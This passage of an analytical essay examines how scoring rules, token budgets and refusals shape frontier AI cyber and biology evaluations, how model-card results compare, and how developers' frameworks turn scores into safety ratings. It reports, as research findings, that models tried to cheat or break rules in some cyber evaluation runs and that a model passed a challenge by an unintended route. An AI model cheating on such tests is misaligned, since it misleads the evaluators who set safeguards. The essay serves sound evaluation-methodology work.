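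The estimate of 367 assumes a curve that eventually reaches 100%. If gpt-oss can't solve some of the challenges at all, the true curve levels off below 100% and may never reach 75%. The measured results can't settle this, because after a few dozen failures, a challenge with a success rate of one in a thousand looks the same as an impossible one.

A small calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose each failed attempt gets the attacker caught with chance d, which ends the campaign, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

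p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of being caught after a failure | p = 25% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 2.0% |

Pass@k with a large k is the right measure if an attacker can keep retrying without being detected, and pass@1 is the right measure if every failure exposes the attacker. Between these cases, a modest chance of detection makes little difference to a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, but it removes most of what an unreliable model could achieve through retries. This is a good argument for OpenAI's practice of reporting a pass@1 test beside its any-success tests. However, most of these tests leave out the defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber range had no defences or monitoring that might have disrupted the model, so a tester can't estimate the chance of detection, d, from the results.

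Attackers who use a hosted model also have to get past its refusals, and they can retry after each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests this with attackers that adapt over many turns. It counts the model's defence as successful at a budget of n attempts only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of them, so the defence's success rate is one minus the attacker's pass@n. If a single attack works 1% of the time, the defence holds through 100 independent attacks only about 37% of the time. Outside the test, account bans raise d.

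### More attempts, more false successes

Repetition also gives a model more chances to succeed for the wrong reason. If each attempt has a chance f of such a false success, the chance of at least one in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f at 1% and 12 attempts, that is 11.4%.

A false success also raises the score more under pass@k than in a plain average of the runs. If a model's only success in 16 runs at a challenge is false, the challenge earns 75% of the credit under OpenAI's pass@12 and about 6% in a plain average. On a set of 63 challenges, this adds 1.2 percentage points to the score under pass@12 and 0.1 in a plain average.

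A flag is too long to guess, but a model may find it without doing the work the challenge is meant to test. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to pass Leaked Token, one of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios, but it used a route OpenAI hadn't intended. This may well be a real ability, since an attacker wouldn't care which route was intended, but it is weak evidence that the model has the particular skills the scenario tests. To keep gpt-oss from looking up answers, Wallace and colleagues blocked every site they could find with a published solution and any page containing the flag, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

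The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found five recent models tried to break the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of cyber runs, depending on the model. At those rates, 12 runs of a task would include at least one such attempt 62% to 84% of the time, if the attempts were spread evenly over the tasks. Most of these attempts need not lead to a false success. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls the rates lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them.

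Reading transcripts is less work under pass@k than it sounds, because only successful runs can contain a false success, and a hard challenge may have only one or two successful runs. A tester without time for that could require at least two successes before crediting a task, as McFadyen and colleagues did when judging which tasks a model could do. With f at 1%, the chance of two or more false successes in 12 attempts is only 0.6%. However, this rule also misses real but rare abilities. A model with a true 5% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 12 attempts 46% of the time, but at least twice only 12% of the time.

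## Can results from different model cards be compared?

Scores from two model cards can be used to rank the models only if the test settings were similar, or if the gap is too large for the settings to explain. Most developers disclose only some of their settings, so readers often can't tell whether either condition holds. OpenAI's scores are hard to compare even with one another, because the company keeps changing its tests.

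### What five developers disclose

The two tables below cover one cyber test and one biology test from each of five developers. The GPT-6 Astra rows come from OpenAI's September 2026 card, the Grok 4 rows from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and the Code World Model rows from Meta's assessment of that open-weight model. The Claude Mythos Preview row uses *Cybench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results on that benchmark, and Mayoral-Vilches, who noted that Anthropic runs Cybench with extended thinking on. The remaining rows come from a July 2025 comparison of developers' testing practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks.

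"Not stated" means the developer does not give that detail for the test. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Cyber test | Effort and caps | Attempts and scoring | Tools | Strongest setting sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | Several effort levels; cap not stated | Five attempts, progress pooled | Source code and debugging tools | No Pro score |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Cybench | Extended thinking; cap – | Ten attempts, pass@1 | – | – |
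| Google DeepMind's models, to July 2025 | – | None mentioned | None mentioned | – |
| Grok 4, Cybench | Not stated | Not stated | Code execution | API version only |
| Code World Model, professional CTFs | 65,536 output tokens per call; 15 minutes per attempt | pass@10 | Command shell and Python | Doesn't apply (open weights) |

| Biology test | Effort and caps | Attempts and scoring | Tools | Strongest setting sold |
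|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, virology troubleshooting | Not stated for the quoted score | Attempts not stated; credit only for a fully correct answer | Not stated | No Pro score |
| Claude models in 2025, long-form virology | – | pass@5 | Various tools and scaffolds | – |
| Google DeepMind's models, to July 2025 | – | None mentioned | None mentioned | – |
| Grok 4, virology, text-only questions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | API and web versions only |
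| Code World Model, human pathogens | 65,536 output tokens per call | – | – | Doesn't apply (open weights) |

Of the five rows, only Meta's gives a cap that another tester could copy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no mention of tools or parallel computation from Meta, so Meta's disclosure improved soon afterwards, at least for this one research model. xAI says it ran Cybench with an open-source framework from AISI, but doesn't give the effort level, budget or number of attempts.

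The rows for Google DeepMind and xAI describe documents from 2025, and newer cards may disclose more. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a November 2025 commentary, accused Google of obscuring many key results in its Gemini 3 card, though that is one writer's opinion.

A stated setting can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave a limit of 1 million tokens in one section. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited token budget. Anyone who had copied the original limit could have run a much weaker test than Anthropic's.

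### What the scoring rule alone can hide

Suppose one developer reports 70% on a set of CTFs at pass@12, and another reports 50% on the same set at pass@1. The first score is compatible with a wide range of single-attempt averages, some of them below 50%, so it doesn't show that the first developer's model is better.

The top of the range is 70%, because extra attempts can't lower a score. A model reaches it if it solves 70% of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest.

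The bottom of the range comes from a model that finds every task equally hard, since retries help it most. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with chance p, then

1 − (1 − p)¹² = 0.70, so p = 1 − 0.30^(1/12) ≈ 9.5%

In general, a score P at pass@k is compatible with any single-attempt average from 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k) up to P. The range widens quickly with k:

| Rule behind a score of 70% | Lowest possible single-attempt average |
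|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70% |
| pass@4 | 26.0% |
| pass@12 | 9.5% |
| pass@30 | 3.9% |

If one model scores 70% at pass@12 and another scores 50% at pass@1, the two results don't show which model is better. The first model's pass@1 score could be anywhere from 9.5% to 70%, so either model could be better in a single attempt. Converting the second model's score to pass@12 doesn't help, because the result could be anything from 50% to almost 100%. If the second model had scored above 70% or below 9.5% at pass@1, the ranking would be clear at both pass@1 and pass@12.

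Real models' single-attempt averages are above the bottom of the possible range. GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.7% at pass@4 on SRE-Bench is compatible with a single-attempt average as low as 25.2%, but OpenAI also published the actual average, 55.9%. Reporting the average removes the uncertainty and requires no extra runs, so developers have little excuse for leaving it out.

Developers report pass@k with different values of k. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported pass@30 for its cyber CTFs, while OpenAI reported pass@12. A model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge would score 78.5% at pass@30 and 46.0% at pass@12. Anthropic's more recent Cybench scores are pass@1, averaged over 30 runs per challenge for most models, so they aren't comparable with its own pass@30 results either.

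Some results can be compared even when a developer doesn't state its rule for scoring repeated attempts. xAI reported 43% for Grok 4 on Cybench without stating the number of attempts. Whatever the rule was, Grok 4's single-attempt average was at most 43%. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89% in single attempts, according to the *Cybench* summary. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, but Opus 4.5 would still have averaged about 78% if it had failed the other five every time. Opus 4.5 therefore did better than Grok 4 under the conditions each developer chose.

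This doesn't show how Grok 4 would have done with Anthropic's budget, because no formula like the one above exists for tokens or effort. Scores on the same benchmark can differ greatly when either changes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in Anthropic's runs, while the newer Opus 5.5 scored 29.2% under Mayoral-Vilches's tight limits.

### Two scores for one model

SecureBio and xAI both tested Grok 4 on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. xAI reported 60% for the API version and 71% for the version in its consumer apps. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 card, SecureBio got 45.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points over ten runs. That is 14 points below xAI's lower score, or about five standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

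The most likely cause is how the testers scored answers. SecureBio prefers to give credit only for a fully correct selection of statements, which OpenAI notes makes the test harder. Ordinary multiple-choice questions would give higher scores, and xAI doesn't state which format it used. Web search might explain why the consumer version did better than the API version, but xAI doesn't state whether search was on. Refusals probably aren't the cause, because SecureBio found them rare or absent in the models it tested, and xAI removed its safeguards for these tests.

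Setting xAI's 60% beside SecureBio's 46.0% for GPT-5 would put Grok 4 well ahead. SecureBio's own results for the two models are almost identical.

xAI also compared its scores with a human baseline of 22.1%. That figure is for the full test, which includes questions with images, while xAI used only the text questions. The mismatch probably matters less than the scoring, because GPT-5 did only about five points better on the text-only questions than on the full test.

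### From 27% to 76% at one developer

Comparisons within one company should be easier, since the same staff often run the same tests. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a December post, the company used two CTF scores to show how fast cyber ability was rising: 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The post doesn't mention the settings. The GPT-5 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) give some of them:

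| Setting | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and scoring | 16 runs, pass@12 | 16 runs, pass@12 |
| Tools | Linux machine with security tools | Linux machine with security tools |
| Context handling | Not stated | Compaction, up to 10 context windows |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Not stated for CTFs |
| Challenges | Over 100, at three levels of difficulty | Professional level only; number not stated |

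OpenAI describes the attempts, scoring and tools in almost the same words in both cards, so these probably didn't change. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether the 27% covers only professional challenges. The clearest difference is that Codex-Max could continue past a full context window up to nine times. Commands in a cyber challenge can print long logs, which quickly fill the window. OpenAI names the model's better handling of long tasks as one of the main causes of its higher cyber scores.

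Separating the model's effect from the setting's would require testing each model with both one context window and ten, which gives four scores. OpenAI published only two scores, so we can't tell how much of the 49-point gap comes from each. Suppose GPT-5 had one window. If Codex-Max would have scored 45% with one window, the better model accounts for 18 points and the longer runs for 31. If Codex-Max would have scored 70%, the split is 43 and 6.

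Even a clean split would be hard to interpret. Codex-Max was the first model that OpenAI trained to work across several context windows, so some of the gain from longer runs is also due to the model. But a tester could also have run GPT-5 with compaction software. UK AISI found that larger budgets with compaction helped older models as well as newer ones, so GPT-5 might have scored above 27% with ten windows.

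Other results give hints about how much came from where:

- Irregular tested Codex-Max without making full use of compaction, because it had too little time to experiment with it. The model solved 26 of 41 challenges and GPT-5 solved 29.
- GPT-5-Codex, released between the two, scored 50%, according to *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*. If it ran under GPT-5's settings, 23 of the 49 points came before OpenAI trained a model for compaction.
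- METR called Codex-Max an incremental improvement. Its estimate of the time horizon rose from 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 to 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR didn't find that compaction helped significantly.
- Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite CTF competitions. In one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors, which suggests that 27% may have understated its ability.

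None of these results settles the question. Irregular used different challenges, METR's result isn't about cyber, and a competition has different tasks and rules from OpenAI's test. Irregular's result is the closest substitute for the missing score for Codex-Max with one context window, and it shows no improvement over GPT-5. The 49-point rise is therefore best attributed to the model and its scaffold together.

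The scoring rule adds more doubt. By the formula above, a pass@12 score of 27% could come from an average single-attempt success rate anywhere from 2.6% to 27%, and a score of 76% from a rate anywhere from 11.2% to 76%. Because these ranges overlap, the two scores alone don't show that the model became more likely to solve a challenge in one attempt. It probably did, because the commentary reports a rise from 53% to 80% on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI scores by pass@1.

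Irregular's results also show how easily a reader can pick the wrong baseline. In the August card, Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, reported that GPT-5 solved 25 of 36 challenges. By November the firm had added five challenges, and GPT-5 had solved 29 of 41. Codex-Max's 26 is comparable only with the later figure.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, asked why the company couldn't have waited a few more days so Irregular could try compaction. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended that the company keep making sure outside testers elicit its models' capabilities sufficiently.

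Comparisons with older results are even harder. In July 2025 OpenAI rebuilt its CTF set, adding more recent challenges and removing trivial ones, so earlier scores come from a different test with the same name.

### How OpenAI's tests changed in 2026

OpenAI changed several tests again between the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 and the GPT-6 Astra card of September:

| Test | July | September |
|---|---|---|
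| ExploitGym | Time limits of two and six hours | No time limit, but a cap on tokens |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Public grading software | An added agent that checks the cause of each crash |
| ExploitBench | Earlier scoring rule | Rule closer to the public leaderboard's |
| Virus packaging | 1,000 sequences, with a graphics processor | 1,100 sequences, without one |

OpenAI notes that the new ExploitBench rule, along with changes to the systems that run the test, slightly raises scores. OpenAI also found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro couldn't trace causes accurately enough, which limited how high a model could score, and its changes to that test fix the problem. Because of changes like these, a reader should take an older model's score from the newest card that reports it.

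That isn't always safe either. Sol's score on the virus-packaging test is 0.529 in both cards, although the number of sequences and the hardware changed. OpenAI may have repeated the test and got the same result, or it may have reused the old number.

Comparing scores from different model cards can hide a difference between models. In September, on six tasks from SecureBio's ReproBAIT test of rebuilding AI tools, the version of Astra without refusal training recovered 83% of the tools' published performance, while Sol recovered 69%. Sol had scored 82% in July on a different set of tasks, so comparing Astra's score with that one would make the two models look about equal.

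Refusals create a similar problem in biology. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on the tacit knowledge test in November 2025, and Astra scored 63.33% in September 2026. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean Astra knew less, because it got 38 of the 60 questions right, refused or didn't fully answer 16, and got only 6 wrong. OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts the 16 as correct. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 86%. The ranking of the two models depends on how these responses are scored, so a comparison has to use the same rule for both.

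### What reporting standards ask for

Researchers have proposed standards that would make such comparisons easier. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Several items on their checklist bear directly on settings:

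- the exact version of the model, and which safety measures were active during the test
- the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail
- representative statistics, such as the mean and the maximum
- the number of runs, with a measure of uncertainty
- results under alternative test conditions

If OpenAI had published a CTF score for Codex-Max with a single context window, readers could have seen how much the extra windows added.

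OpenAI's virology entry for Astra meets part of the checklist. It gives the number of questions, the scoring method, the human baseline and the score with and without refusals, but the text doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error. SecureBio's results in the GPT-5 card include both for the same kind of test, so the information is easy to publish.

"Sufficient detail" is open to interpretation, since a developer could describe its prompts at length and leave out the token budget. McCaslin and colleagues mention an earlier checklist for running evaluations that includes specifying compute budgets. Their own standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every item with a badly elicited test, but outsiders could then see what was wrong with it.

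The standard covers chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly simple to extend to cyber. If some details could help someone misuse a model, they suggest that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers are unlikely to need to do this for effort levels and numbers of attempts, because these reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

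The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows how far developers were from such a standard in July 2025. It covered seven companies:

| Company | Parallel attempts and tools |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | pass@30 on cyber CTFs; pass@5 on long-form virology; specific tools named |
| OpenAI | pass@12 on cyber CTFs; consensus@32 on multiple-choice biology; specific tools named |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | None mentioned |
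| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported |

Anthropic and OpenAI had tested versions of their models without safety training. Neither reported retraining a model to perform better in a particular dangerous area, so even the two most open companies had left out one form of elicitation or hadn't disclosed it. xAI published the Grok 4 card the following month, with results for biology, chemistry and cyber, so the entry for xAI soon went out of date. But the card lacks the details the institute had credited to Anthropic and OpenAI.

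### One protocol for several models

If developers don't disclose enough to compare their results, one outside body can test several models itself. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, this way. They published the results on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release and shortly before the planned release of its weights.

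The institutes tested the models on ExploitBench and on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. K3 had ten attempts at the range, each with up to 100 million tokens. The institutes turned off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure what those models could do without refusing. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cyber as of June. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On the range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

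K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, and the two best models completed it six and seven times. If K3 were as able as the model with seven, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. For the model with six, the figure is about 6%. K3 also ranked below both models on average number of steps, so the ranking is fairly secure for these conditions. A reader could not have ranked the models as confidently from the developers' own cards.

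The institutes call their assessment preliminary and admit several limits. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of attack, so K3's margin of error is wider. The cyber range has no active defenders and deliberately includes a route for the attacker. The institutes also don't give any model's effort level, the setting that developers label least consistently.

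Even when testers use the same protocol and settings, a newer model's training data may contain more about a public test than an older model's. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated, because the model might have seen the vulnerabilities in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different published one and used that instead.

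Sample sizes can also differ within one institute's results. When UK AISI compared nine models on The Last Ones, three had about ten runs each at up to 100 million tokens, and four had five runs each at that budget. Runs of the two oldest models stopped at 10 million tokens. The plotted results at high token budgets are therefore less certain for some models than for others.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* avoids part of the problem because Irregular ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from the same company, on the same versions of its tests. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. According to the Astra card, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, while Sol solved six. Astra did better on both measures, and together they show that it is also more reliable.

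UK AISI planned a wider comparison of K3 with other models once its weights were public, using 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That test is small enough to repeat for every new open-weight model. But AISI has found in other work that the newest models gain most from larger budgets, so a cap this low could make the gap between K3 and the leading closed models look smaller than it is.

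## Would another setting change a safety decision?

The choice of settings affects safety only when different settings would have led the developer to use different safeguards. Often they wouldn't have, because the developer had already applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The choice could matter a great deal when a model is just below a threshold, when a developer claims that a model hasn't reached the highest level, or when a model's weights are open.

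### What the rules require

OpenAI's rule is the most explicit. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) calls for tests that approximate everything the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model. It lists three ways to do this: using "the highest-capability tier of system settings", testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and using the best scaffolds available. OpenAI also adjusts the tests to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release.

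Read literally, this rule conflicts with OpenAI's use of the standard model as a proxy for Pro, the higher tier. But the framework covers a new deployment only if that deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a safeguards report. If OpenAI has rated the standard model High and written a safeguards report for it, OpenAI can argue that Pro needs no separate assessment unless Pro might reach Critical. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, settles unclear cases.

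Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets the company choose its own test settings. Version 3.1 (2026) explains that Anthropic can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, and acknowledges that they may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. Version 3.4 (July 2026) commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model it covers. The rules for these reports set no effort level, token budget or number of attempts. An outside reviewer could object to weak settings, but Anthropic promises a full external review mainly when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits important information.

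The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aims to give models the kind of scaffolding that people are likely to build around them, which is closer to a realistic setting than to the strongest one.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering) as one thing testers can adapt to avoid under-elicitation. Testers have to at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, as well as the tools and scaffolding it will have in ordinary use. Matching a criminal with a few hundred dollars might take a moderate thinking budget, while matching a well-funded state probably takes the strongest configuration available. In May 2026, OpenAI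 (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI.

| Rules | Setting they call for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The strongest, adjusted to the access attackers will have |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Left to the company |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A realistic one, with scaffolding people are likely to build |
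| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | At least as strong as the relevant attackers could manage |

### From a score to a rating

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test before running it. Staff put the results into a capabilities report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a closer investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

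A score doesn't determine the rating on its own. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so it could discount a low score from a test with a small token cap, but only if the report mentions the cap and somebody recognises that it was too small.

A developer can also allow for what the test may have missed by adding a safety margin. Let s be the measured score, T the threshold and m the margin. A cautious developer treats the model as over the threshold if

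s + m ≥ T

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability and says it takes this uncertainty into account, but gives no figure for m. The EU Code also requires a safety margin, which should cover uncertainties including under-elicitation.

AISI's illustration of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million shows how large m may need to be. AISI warns that such a shift could cross thresholds relevant to risk assessments, but whether it does depends on the threshold:

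| Threshold | Result at 2 million tokens (5%) | Result at 50 million tokens (30%) | Does the budget change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over | Over | No |
| 20% | Below | Over | Yes |
| 40% | Below | Below | No |

With a threshold of 20%, a developer who measured a score of 5% at 2 million tokens would need to add a margin of at least 15 points. A margin of 10 points would still lead to the wrong decision. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, as AISI roughly found, the model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens, so it would still score below the threshold in a test at 10 million.

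No fixed number of points works as m for every test, because some scores rise steeply with the budget and others barely change. A developer can estimate m better by using the model's curve of score against budget to predict the gain between the tested budget and the budget an attacker could use.

In its first policy, Anthropic tried to define its margin as a sixfold "scaling buffer" between what the tests covered and the point of danger. An October 2024 review, included on its page about the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), found that its evaluations in one domain hadn't been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. The review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk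 of substantial under-elicitation was low, and began tracking such gaps.

By May 2025, Anthropic had moved the burden of proof. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible techniques for improving trained models advanced surprisingly fast. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In principle, this rule handles weak tests well, because a failure at 2 million tokens is too little evidence to justify the weaker safeguards. But Anthropic itself judged whether its evidence was good enough. It replaced this version in February 2026.

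### Why the setting often makes no difference

OpenAI has made at least two safety decisions without conclusive results. On August 7, 2025, it treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It had done the same for ChatGPT agent.

Exactly a year later, OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), this was a preliminary assessment, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter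 security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights.

In both cases, a better score at a stronger setting would only have supported precautions that OpenAI was already taking. GPT-5.6 missed only one of the four laboratory-knowledge thresholds, ProtocolQA, and its High rating would have been the same if more computation had lifted it over that threshold.

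Treating a model as High as a precaution also takes fairly little extra work once the safeguards exist. OpenAI notes that it can reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next, so most deployments may need few new ones. A developer in that position has little reason to spend weeks determining whether a model is just above or just below the High threshold.

Anthropic's policy has a similar effect in biology. The April 2026 version commits the company to keeping or improving its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that block harmful requests and controls on who gets exemptions. The next threshold concerns novel weapons, so a higher score that is still below that threshold leaves the planned protections unchanged.

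That version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. It has no cyber threshold, so a Cybench score can't move a model across one, whatever settings Anthropic uses. Anthropic can still act on the score, and its 2025 policy mentioned tiered access and phased releases as possible responses to strong cyber abilities.

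Anthropic has also taken precautions over AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research work, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, so less depended on whether the determination was right.

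### Where a stronger setting could change the decision

Precaution also depends on test results. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra because the model had performed so strongly in preliminary evaluations. If OpenAI had capped every attempt at a small budget, Astra might have looked much like its predecessor, and OpenAI might have seen no need for precautions. Ruling out a level also requires an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, which is the main argument for testing at the strongest setting.

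The choice of test settings matters most at the Critical level, where a rating has much greater consequences. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, while a Critical rating also requires them during development. After a Critical rating, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Such measures can delay training and research and add computing overhead, as happened in August 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training for deployment and kept its largest planned run of frontier training on hold. A significant number of research workloads related to Astra and cyber also stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI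 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening of its standards, so Astra's test results probably explain only some of the delays and overhead.

With consequences like these, a developer can't treat every model as Critical as a precaution, and it has an incentive to prefer a setting that keeps a model below the threshold. A claim about the Critical level in cyber needs tests like OpenAI's days-long parallel runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's single scores on the Critical tests in biology don't let outsiders check a similar claim there.

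The thresholds also indicate which settings are relevant. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, who might use a subscription with its default settings. Its Critical threshold in cyber concerns a "tool-augmented" model that works without human help, so a test without good tools can't show that a model is below it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns attackers such as moderately resourced teams of experts, who could easily pay for maximum effort and many attempts. A developer therefore needs to test at larger budgets for the higher threshold than for the lower one.

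### Open weights

A margin that is adequate for a hosted model may be too small for an open-weight one, because a developer that has underestimated an ability can't recall or monitor a model that people have already downloaded.

Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a new deployment that needs its own assessment, even if OpenAI has already tested the model for use on its own servers. Attackers have more options once the weights are public, so the earlier result may no longer be relevant.

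A High rating also has different consequences for an open-weight model, because someone running it on their own computer avoids the classifiers and account bans that let OpenAI sell access to a High model. A developer that follows its framework might therefore have to keep the weights private. A few extra points from a stronger setting could decide whether the weights are released, whereas for a hosted model they might only change how strict the monitoring is.

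### Has a setting ever changed a rating?

A clear example would be a model that a developer rated below a threshold, then rated above it after a retest that changed only the setting. OpenAI's decisions on Astra come close. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, less than four weeks after OpenAI said it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and additional evaluations. That could mean stronger settings, new tests or both, so it doesn't show that a setting made the difference.

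GPT-5.2-Codex is closer in one respect, since OpenAI rated it below High in cyber for lack of consistency, which it measures with pass@1 on CVE-Bench. If OpenAI had instead counted a task as solved when any attempt succeeded, the case for a High rating would have been stronger, although OpenAI might still have made the same decision.

A setting has also changed whether a model passed a test without changing its safety rating. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 Pro passed the expert baseline for tacit knowledge and standard GPT-5.5 didn't, but OpenAI already treated its models as High in biology. If GPT-5.5 had been the first model near the High threshold, and OpenAI had relied on this test alone, the choice between standard and Pro could have decided the rating.

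Outsiders would have trouble spotting a real case in which another setting changed a safety decision, because they would need results at both settings and developers usually publish only one. A developer that tests a stronger setting privately and raises the rating before release may publish only the final decision. And when a developer takes a precautionary decision early, nobody finds out what it would have decided from the weaker setting alone.

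### Testing again as prices fall

A decision can also become outdated after release. Suppose attackers can spend B dollars per attempt, and the model reaches the threshold only with a budget that costs C dollars today. If the price of tokens falls by a factor of r every year, the attackers can afford that budget after

log(C / B) / log(r) years

With B at $1,000 and C at $8,000, the wait depends heavily on how fast prices fall:

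| Yearly fall in price | Time until attackers can afford the budget |
|---|---|
| By half | 3 years |
| To a quarter | 1.5 years |
| To a tenth | About 11 months |

These rates are only examples, but they show that a test result can become outdated while a model is still on sale. A developer that expects to offer a hosted model for two years should test at the budget an attacker could afford at the end of that period. An open-weight model can be used indefinitely, so no fixed allowance for falling prices is enough.

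For ordinary CTFs, current prices already justify large token budgets. An average AISI run costs about $10, so almost any attacker can afford a cap of 50 million tokens, and a developer can't defend a cap of 2 million by calling larger budgets unrealistic. Falling prices matter more for the most expensive configurations, such as many agents searching for weaknesses in parallel for days.

Scaffolds and prompting methods improve as well. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to comprehensively reassess even an existing model once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. It counted calendar time because it had no good way to measure the improvements. A fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests also triggered a reassessment.

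In the 2026 policy, the regular risk reports take over part of this role. They cover every model that Anthropic offers publicly, including older ones, but Anthropic could describe the original test results without rerunning the tests. OpenAI commits to watching for better elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed", with no fixed interval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Both take place before the price of running the released model starts to fall.

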